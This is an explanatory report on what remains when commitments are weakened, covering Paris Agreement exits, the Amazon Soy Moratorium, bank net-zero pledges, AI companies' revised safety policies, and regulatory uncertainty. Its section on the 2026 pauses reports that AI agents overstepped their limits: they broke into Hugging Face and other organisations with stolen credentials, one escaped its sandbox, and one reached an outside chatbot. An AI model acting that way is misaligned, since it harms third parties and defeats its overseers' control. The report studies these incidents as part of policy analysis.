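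No other country had left the agreement by the time the second American exit took effect. Schmidt notes that in 2017 the chair of the least developed countries' group called the American decision a "betrayal", while other governments reaffirmed their commitments. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Arias and Bassan-Nygate (2026) write that public support around the world remains largely intact even when a country as central as the United States pulls out. They expect a withdrawal announcement to influence mainly the leader's own supporters.

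However, staying in the agreement is weak evidence of continued effort, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Governments were supposed to submit new targets by February 2025, and fewer than one in ten did so on time. The American order was only three weeks old at the deadline, so it can't explain most of the delay. A better test would be whether the American withdrawal led other countries to choose weaker targets, but nobody can observe what they would have chosen if the United States had stayed.

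It is also hard to isolate how the Paris exits affected American credibility on other matters, because the second came amid many other withdrawals that also give governments reason to doubt American promises. Good Authority's *Good to know: exiting an international organization* reports that the United States had never left more than two international organisations in a year. In January 2026, it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, six of them formal organisations of the kind that researchers count.

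### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

The Amazon Soy Moratorium is one of the few voluntary industry pledges with good evidence of a large effect. In July 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the main companies trading Brazilian soy agreed not to buy beans grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. The pledge was initially for two years, but the companies kept renewing it and made it indefinite in 2016. Satellite images could show which fields had recently been forest, so a farmer who cleared land for soy risked losing most buyers.

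In the two years before the traders' moratorium, nearly 30 per cent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1 per cent. Brazil was also tightening its enforcement against deforestation over this period, so these figures alone don't show how much of the fall was due to the moratorium.

Heilmayr and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, used three comparisons to separate the moratorium's effect from those of policing and soy prices. They compared forest clearing before and after 2006, on land suitable and unsuitable for soy, and in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, which the moratorium did not cover. Stricter policing throughout the Amazon should reduce clearing on both kinds of land there, while a change in soy prices should affect suitable land in both regions. The moratorium should produce an extra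 reduction only on suitable land in the Amazon.

Heilmayr and colleagues estimated that the moratorium prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, give or take 9,000. If the traders' rule pushed some clearing from the Amazon into the Cerrado, the net reduction would be smaller. They also concluded that the pledge depended on public property registers and government monitoring of deforestation, so the companies could not have achieved this alone.

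Many farmers resented the moratorium because it penalised clearing that Brazilian law allowed. The state of Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy producer, passed a law in 2024 that removed tax benefits from companies with environmental rules stricter than the legal minimum. In August 2025, officials at Brazil's competition authority ordered the moratorium suspended, arguing that the traders were acting as a cartel. Courts delayed both measures, but the Mato Grosso law took effect on 1 January 2026. Within days, the association representing the largest traders announced that it was leaving the moratorium.

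The traders left together because they would all lose the same tax benefits by staying, so their departure is weak evidence of whether one company would have followed another. It is too early to measure the effect on the forest, partly because farmers often graze cattle on cleared land for several years before planting soy. Deforestation across the whole Amazon is also a poor measure of that effect. It rose steeply between 2019 and 2021 while the moratorium was in force, largely because of cattle ranching and weaker law enforcement.

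### Net-zero pledges

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its members much faster. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks that promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, and it grew to more than 140. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Trump's re-election, and the rest of the six largest American banks had followed by early January. Republican politicians had been threatening the banks with antitrust action for coordinating their climate policies.

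Large Canadian and Japanese banks left over the next few months. In April 2025, the remaining members dropped the alliance's requirement to align their lending with a 1.5 °C limit on global warming. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. On 3 October 2025, the members voted to close the alliance.

Unlike the Paris Agreement, the alliance became less useful to its members as others left. A bank could no longer say its main competitors were under the same constraints, and the remaining banks became easier targets for critics. The American departures seem to have caused at least part of the collapse, because the European banks that left were under much less pressure from American politicians. Some banks might have left anyway, since oil companies were also retreating from their climate plans.

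The alliance's end may have changed lending very little because the pledges had done so little. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared lending by European banks with and without net-zero commitments. The committed banks did not reduce credit to the high-emission industries they had targeted or lend more to renewable energy projects, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets. If these findings hold for the alliance generally, unchanged lending after 2025 would not show that the banks had kept their promise.

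BP's retreat was more gradual. In 2020, it pledged to cut its oil and gas production by 40 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. It reduced the planned cut to 25 per cent in February 2023 and abandoned it two years later in favour of increasing production. BP's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the day of the first retreat, but the company had also announced record annual profits that morning. The rise therefore does not prove that investors welcomed the weaker target, though they did not obviously punish BP for it.

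### What remains when a commitment ends

To find out whether a commitment left a lasting effect, it is not enough to compare conduct before and after. Suppose the share of new soy fields that replace forest, which fell from 30 to 1 per cent, now rises to 10 per cent. It might seem that 20 of the 29 points of improvement, or about 70 per cent, have survived. But suppose that, because of government enforcement, the share would have fallen to 15 per cent without any moratorium. The moratorium's own effect was then 14 points while it was in force, of which only 5 remain:

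surviving share of the effect = (15 − 10) / (15 − 1) ≈ 36%

The soy traders' method remains usable because Brazil's satellites and property registers still exist. Any buyer can continue to refuse soy from newly cleared land, and a government could turn the traders' rule into law. Brazil's existing forest law is weaker than the moratorium. It generally requires landowners in the Amazon forest to preserve 80 per cent of their property but lets them apply to clear the rest, and farmers who want to clear it for soy may now find buyers.

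Data and laws can also disappear if the government that maintains them turns against their purpose. During the first American exit from the Paris Agreement, the federal government continued to publish its annual inventory of greenhouse gas emissions. In 2025, it missed the deadline for submitting the inventory to the United Nations for the first time, and it proposed to end most emissions reporting by companies. Congress passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022, after the country rejoined the agreement, but cut many of them back in July 2025. Policies outside the federal government's control lasted better. About two dozen state governors belong to an alliance, founded the day the first exit was announced in 2017, that still aims to meet the agreement's goals.

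The commercial hacking agreement left a standard that other countries could use. China made a similar promise to Britain in October 2015, and leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the same rule a month later. When the United States brought its charges in December 2018, Britain and other allies publicly accused China of breaking these commitments. The commitments gave them a clearer basis for complaint than they would have had in 2014, but did not stop the hacking. China had kept its hackers and their skills, so it could resume whenever restraint stopped being worthwhile.

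Individual banks kept some of their own climate targets after leaving the alliance, whose published guidance remained available. But a bank can drop its own target without persuading anyone else, and Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions in February 2025, two months after it left.

A withdrawal can improve the agreement for those who remain. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty to keep cooperating, but that the damaged relations hinder negotiations on other subjects. Reform is possible only if enough members still support the treaty's purpose. The banks tried to save their alliance by asking less of its members, and it closed less than six months later.

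## What happened when AI companies weakened their commitments?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt work on dangerous models in February 2026, but nine months later it voluntarily delayed training its next model. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival did, but in 2026 it paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release. Both companies therefore still showed restraint after weakening their commitments. However, most of these steps followed incidents, whereas the written promises were supposed to prevent harm.

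### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Anthropic's RSP tied required safeguards to levels of AI capability. For example, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

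Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, weakened the company's policy as a whole and withdrew the pause commitment within it. The new version contains two lists instead. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

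Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe the main changes:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short | Pause development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold |
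| Rivals' safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own if rivals' are weaker | Anthropic starts lower and does more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It kept its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It had activated these in May 2025, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons and to protect the model weights from theft.

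The ASL-3 safeguards are also the best evidence that the old policy changed the company's conduct. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by the employee who led the rewrite, says that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with such weapons. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them on the company's products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. The policy gave busy teams with different priorities a shared goal.

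Few people inside an AI company have said as plainly as Karnofsky what would have happened without a commitment, but he has an interest in the policy's reputation. He is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He worries that the company focused on protecting model weights and neglected duller security improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

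Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. The old policy had promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable regardless of what others did.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the test results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that governments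 and rivals would act once a model crossed a threshold, but they were unlikely to do so if the company couldn't say for certain that one had.

The next set of safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that stopping the most capable states from stealing model weights was "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capability levels within two years. He saw no way to prepare in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's products so heavily that the effect would be similar.

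The promise was therefore becoming harder to keep when Anthropic dropped it, as Kydland and Prescott's theory of time inconsistency would predict. The timing is also compatible with Karnofsky's explanation that the company had learned from experience that the promise was badly designed. He had argued for the change for about a year.

Karnofsky disagrees with the part of the official reasoning that treats the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. His disagreement matters because a conditional promise helps only if rivals would also prefer that everyone hold back. If some would keep going regardless, Anthropic's offer to do more when others do more may never take effect.

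Another argument for the change is that it makes Anthropic more likely to admit that a model is dangerous. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to halt work, which gave it a reason not to do so. Suppose that under the old policy it would have admitted the danger for 40 per cent of dangerous models and halted work on half of those, or 20 per cent of the total, while under the new policy it admits the danger for 90 per cent but halts work on only a tenth of those, or 9 per cent of the total. It would then halt work less than half as often but warn the public more than twice as often.

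These numbers are invented, but they show that more warnings make up for fewer halts only if somebody can act on the warnings. Anthropic gave slow government action as a reason for rewriting the policy, so it can't be confident that anyone will.

### Had people relied on the promise?

Some critics say that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the RSP bound the company, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. This is plausible, since Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. At least some of them probably had the pause commitment in mind.

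Anthropic says that its policy and similar ones also helped shape laws in California and New York and a European code of practice. A law that makes a company follow its own safety framework is less demanding if the company can remove the rule that would have required it to halt.

In reply, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that the company was responsible for this impression. Williams and Freund likewise say that the company failed to correct it, but they were less troubled than some other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

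The warning Karnofsky refers to covered specific circumstances, not a general right to drop the promise. In 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

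Anthropic did not use that exception in 2026. In version 3.0, it says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". In its original proposal for such policies, METR suggested that a company using an exception should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic avoided having to make that statement by rewriting the policy early, though Karnofsky does not believe that today's systems pose a high risk of catastrophe.

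Anthropic therefore seems to have acted within its rules while disappointing expectations it had let grow. It revised its commitment openly, whereas Zhu found many silent revisions. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to admit a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper and ignore it. That is fair, but outsiders now have good reason to put less trust in any promise that Anthropic can rewrite, especially one it has not yet had to sacrifice anything to keep.

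Anthropic has kept rewriting its policy. It lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 in April and May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. The company published marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but anyone holding it to the policy still has to keep up with five versions in less than five months.

Anthropic has replaced its pause commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but not "hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met one of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this.

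This shows that a non-binding goal can accompany real work. But Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve and judged the result itself. Downs and colleagues would expect a good record on goals chosen that way, whether or not publishing them changed the company's behaviour.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals. In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

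Google DeepMind had published a looser version two months earlier. It described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, has a similar effect. Its most serious thresholds apply only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model that adds little to what a rival's model already makes possible might not reach them.

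Such clauses have a reasonable purpose, because if a dangerous ability is already freely available, one company's safeguards may do little except drive customers elsewhere. But if every company may weaken its safeguards towards those of its least careful rival, that rival can lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions partly guard against this, because they do not allow it simply to match the rival. Anthropic's version 3.0 also commits the company to making a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the costs are similar.

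To apply these clauses reliably, a company must also know whether its rivals' standards are low enough to justify lowering its own, and companies often lack that knowledge. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), OpenAI's leaders cited their September 2026 pause as an example of how hard it is to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

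OpenAI, Google and xAI defended the disputed releases described earlier by arguing that their ordinary rules did not apply. This was easier than relying on competitor clauses, which none of them did, because it didn't require them to announce that they were lowering their safeguards.

### Weapons and military use

AI companies began relaxing their limits on military work before they loosened their safety frameworks. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still prohibited using its products to develop weapons. In November 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, whose standard terms prohibit military use. The following month, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve defences against drones.

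On 4 February 2025, Google removed its weapons pledge, which had also ruled out surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google published its revised safety framework, with the clause about other developers, the same day. By the end of July 2025, the US Department of Defense had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

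Anthropic accepted military work but still barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 24 February 2026, the day the new RSP took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of that week to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with Hegseth's department, which it said included similar protections.

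In a single week, the same company withdrew one commitment and kept another, even though keeping it did the company considerable harm. The dispute probably did not cause the RSP rewrite, since Karnofsky had been working on the new version for a year. Anthropic may have kept its limits on military use partly because they covered specific acts that a customer was requesting at the time, so everyone would have seen it give way. The pause commitment concerned a future danger that Anthropic had found difficult even to measure.

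### Did one company's weakening lead to the next?

Anthropic withdrew its commitment ten months after OpenAI added its competitor clause and a year after Google added one, but this order is weak evidence that Anthropic followed their example. Anthropic had put an exception in its policy in 2023 that applied if rivals were reckless, and widened it in October 2024, before OpenAI or Google added their clauses. METR had recommended that kind of flexibility from the start, so the clauses may all come from its proposal, which all three companies could read.

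The companies also faced the same pressures, so each might have made its change even if the others had not. Competition was increasing, and Anthropic described a political climate that had shifted from safety towards economic growth. Growing demand from the Pentagon could explain why several companies relaxed their limits on military work within about a year.

Imitation of weakened commitments is still plausible. Anthropic claims that the original RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, which they did three and eight months later. If a company can influence its rivals by strengthening its policy, it can probably also influence them by weakening it. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 of the RSP as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

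Amodei says Anthropic's practices influence its rivals partly through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, withdrawing the pause commitment would have reduced the pressure on rivals to make one, even if no rival ever mentioned it.

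By summer 2026, the AI Safety Index's reviewers were criticising four companies for weakening or dropping pledges to pause. Some may have been following others, or all four may have been responding to the same market. A rival's internal discussion of Anthropic's decision would be better evidence of whether weakening spreads. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any use of its competitor clause, so that kind of imitation, at least, should be public.

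### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's systems used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among a series of incidents that companies disclosed between July and September. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google reported that their models had also broken into other companies during tests.

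The companies then held back some of their work:

| When | Step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its discovery of three break-ins |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents, including an agent that reached an outside chatbot |
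| 28 September | News that OpenAI is shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's first pause followed an obvious failure. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic announced its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing the three break-ins.

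OpenAI's written framework may also have had an effect, since its "Critical" threshold applies during development. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. The pause is consistent with the framework, but OpenAI had just learned that its agents had attacked another business, which was reason enough to tighten controls without any framework.

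Accounts of the September pause agree that incidents prompted it but differ on which ones. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays an account from the technology site TechCrunch, which includes an agent gaining access to a public chatbot during a training task. The Associated Press (AP) connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If the AP is right, fear of the government's reaction could have played a part. The White House Accord can't have required the pause, because it was voluntary and companies signed it only afterwards.

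Commercial motives are harder to rule out. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training could have freed some of that capacity, which would make the pause less of a sacrifice. Employees were also resigning, and former researchers were issuing public warnings. OpenAI insists that the pause hurt it competitively. Both can be true, since a pause can help current customers while delaying the next model.

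Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also protected OpenAI itself. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. A business that buys an AI agent doesn't want it to exceed its instructions, and after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could expect much of the blame for another. Chemical companies had a similar motive for making their plants safer under Responsible Care, because an explosion would have hurt them too. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that a company would hold back a reliable, profitable model whose dangers fall mainly on outsiders.

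### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's November delay is the most interesting case because no accident forced it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, the company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) instead describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

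Amodei said the main purpose of the delay was to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment with human values and intentions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more. The old RSP would also have required better protection for the weights at higher capability levels, so Anthropic was pursuing one of the policy's aims after withdrawing the promise that enforced it.

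Six weeks is a modest but not trivial delay. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. But if Anthropic had planned to start in January anyway, it would have given up nothing, and outsiders can't check its original schedule.

Several developments may have contributed to the decision. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. In October, the company had also announced plans for a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Amodei was also asking for laws that would slow the whole industry, and this request sounds more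 sincere if the company making it has already slowed down.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced it. Newly listed shares often move sharply, so the rise doesn't show that investors wanted more caution. But it counts against the idea that investors always punish restraint, which is one of the fears behind competitor clauses.

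In the same essay, Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is a unilateral promise to halt, like the one in the old RSP, but its trigger is even less clearly defined. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong about safety. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic and OpenAI have only partly kept their newer promises to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

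A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed something close to the old RSP. They want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Unlike the old RSP, the rule would apply to all developers, so that careful companies would not fall behind.

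### Do weakened commitments stop mattering?

After weakening its commitments in February 2026, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, met a public goal early and delayed a major training run. If weakened commitments simply stopped mattering, it should have relaxed its safeguards or at least stopped adding to them. One explanation is that the old policy had changed the organisation by creating teams, tools and habits that remained after it was weakened. Another is that Anthropic's leaders cared about these risks all along and would have done the same without publishing a policy. Karnofsky's account of the filters supports the first explanation, but only for that safeguard, and the November delay fits both.

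The pauses also show that a company can hold back without promising to, which makes the old promise look less necessary, but they don't offer the same protection. The RSP was meant to stop work before a dangerous model caused harm and to keep it stopped until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into another company, and the first pause lasted two weeks. The break-ins have had no significant consequences so far, but a company that waits for an incident before slowing down is relying on the first serious one being small enough to learn from.

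## Do mixed signals from regulators weaken voluntary restraint?

Companies invest less in meeting a rule when they doubt it will take effect, according to studies of American power plants. Voluntary restraint should weaken in the same way if companies exercise it mainly to avoid regulation. The behaviour of AI companies fits this theory only partly. They published more safety frameworks after the US government reversed its policy in 2025, although some of those frameworks became easier to relax.

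### Restraint as a way to avoid rules

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a polluter and a regulator who can make a voluntary agreement, knowing that legislation may follow if they don't. The polluter has reason to agree because an agreement leaves it freer to choose the cheapest way of cutting pollution.

Suppose binding rules would cost a firm 100 and are 60 per cent likely if it does nothing. Its expected loss is 60, so it will accept voluntary restraint costing up to 60 to avert the rules. If a new government makes the rules only 10 per cent likely, that limit falls to 10. A firm that bargains well will pay less than the limit.

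The firm must also believe that restraint will make rules less likely. If restraint would lower the chance of rules from 60 to 30 per cent, it is worth at most 30 per cent of what the rules would cost the firm. If the government seems set on the same rules whatever the firm does, restraint is worth nothing as a way of avoiding them. A regulator can therefore weaken voluntary restraint by seeming unlikely to regulate, or by seeming determined to regulate whatever firms do.

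A threat to regulate a whole industry also invites free-riding, which Dawson and Segerson (2003) examine in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. If voluntary action averts the rules, every firm escapes them, including those that did nothing. Suppose the rules would cost each of five similar firms 100, and one firm could lower the chance of rules by 10 percentage points. That would save each firm an expected 10, or 50 in total, but the firm acting alone will spend no more than 10.

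*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a threat of regulation that comes from the public. Citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so companies can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign isn't worthwhile. If a law would be worth 100 to campaigners and winning it would take 40 in time and money, companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily providing 60 of the benefit. If winning the law would take 90, because the government is hostile to regulation, companies need to provide only 10.

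Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases when membership rose. This supports the theory, but conservation groups can also embarrass a polluter or organise a boycott, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole effect.

The other evidence for the theory is mixed. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars think voluntary programmes work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. She cites Khanna and Damon's study of the 33/50 programme, among others, for this view, but later researchers questioned that study's favourable result.

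### When firms doubt that a rule will last

Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, studied a rare case in which some firms had more reason than others to doubt the same rule. In 2005, the EPA announced tighter limits, starting in 2010, on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants in the eastern United States. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the area, argued in court that the rule should not cover them. The court did not settle the question for their plants until December 2008, when it kept Florida and Texas under the rule and exempted Minnesota.

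A plant can cut its sulphur emissions by installing a scrubber, which is expensive to build but cheap to run, or by buying cleaner coal, which needs little investment but costs more every year. Among generating units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely than those in other covered states to have installed one by 2009. In 2010, after the ruling, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than the others to install one. While they waited, plants in the three states seem to have bought cleaner coal, though the evidence for this is weaker.

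Overall, units in the three states cut their emission rates barely more than units in states the rule never covered. Doubt about the rule seems to have removed nearly all of its early effect there. Dorsey estimates that the delay also cost plants in Florida and Texas a few hundred million dollars in pollution permits.

Waiting can make sense even for a firm that expects a rule to survive. Suppose a scrubber costs 60 and saves the firm 100 if the court upholds the rule, but nothing if it doesn't. At a 70 per cent chance of survival, building now gains the firm an average of 10 (0.7 × 100 − 60). If the firm waits for the ruling, it can build only if the rule survives. Even if the delay then costs it 10, it gains 30 (100 − 60 − 10), and it loses nothing if the rule is struck down, so waiting gains it an average of 21 (0.7 × 30). Building now is better only if the chance of survival is above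 about 86 per cent.

Plants in the three states were already newer and cleaner than the others, so they may have had less to gain from scrubbers. But Dorsey found a similar difference in emissions when he compared units of similar age and past emissions, and again when he looked only at companies that ran plants in both groups of states.

Firms may also distrust a new policy because the government reversed a different one. Many American states require utilities to get a share of their electricity from renewable sources. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) found that firms invested less in new renewable plants in states that had earlier passed and repealed laws restructuring the electricity industry. Fabrizio told a student newspaper that the requirements had no significant effect in those states, while other states saw a marked increase in new renewable generation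 (The Daily Free Press' *BU prof. finds hidden costs in clean resources*). States that reverse their policies may also put investors off in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reversal less well than Dorsey's does.

Uncertainty about enforcement can reduce pollution. In *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022) studied federal limits on toxic emissions from coal plants. They estimated that plant owners at one point thought the chance of enforcement was only 43 per cent. Resolving the uncertainty early would have raised owners' profits by $1.39 billion, but also the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. This is probably because uncertainty had led some plants to close, since the study found that early certainty would have reduced pollution if closures had been unlikely.

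These three studies show that firms respond to how likely a rule is to last. But the firms were deciding how to prepare for rules that governments had already adopted, and no single power plant could have prevented a rule by cutting its emissions. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence that firms restrain themselves to prevent rules.

### Publicity about one violator

A regulator can also influence many firms by publicising what it found at one. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces a year. In 2009, OSHA adopted a standard policy of issuing a press release about any workplace whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest.

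In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened near workplaces whose penalties were just above or just below OSHA's cutoff for issuing a press release. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so the two groups should have been alike except for the publicity. A press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, a fall of 73 per cent. Serious accidents also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. A 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the exact number is uncertain.

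Employers may have feared their own workers more than they feared OSHA. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that workplaces improved in areas where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers leverage to demand safer conditions, and unions help them use it. If employers had simply concluded that OSHA was getting tougher, workplaces should have improved in both kinds of area.

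The 73 per cent figure comes from OSHA publicising breaches of binding rules that its inspectors had found, so it is a poor guide to what happens when journalists report that an AI company broke its own safety framework. A rival that reads about the broken pledge may have no inspector to fear, and it can defend itself by pointing to different wording in its own framework.

### What happens when central banks give guidance

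Central banks often try to influence people's decisions today by saying what they expect to do later, a practice called forward guidance. If people believe that interest rates will stay low for years, they may borrow and spend more now. *The Effect of Central Bank Credibility on Forward Guidance* uses a model fitted to American data and finds that output and inflation respond less favourably to guidance when people only partly believe it.

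Guidance about the distant future may do little even if people believe it. In *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations* (2020), Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues gave more than 25,000 Americans randomly chosen information about inflation and interest rates. Information about rates this year and next strongly affected people's expectations, but information about later years had no additional effect. Large companies employ people to follow policy, so they probably look further ahead than households do.

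The Reserve Bank of Australia gave guidance on interest rates during the pandemic that it later had to abandon. Through most of 2020 and 2021, it indicated that it did not expect to raise rates for at least three years, and later not until 2024. It supported this guidance by targeting a low interest rate on three-year government bonds. The bank's *Review of the Yield Target* found that the target worked for much of the period but lost effect as investors changed their expectations for rates. Many investors had stopped believing the guidance before the bank dropped the target in late 2021 and raised rates in May 2022.

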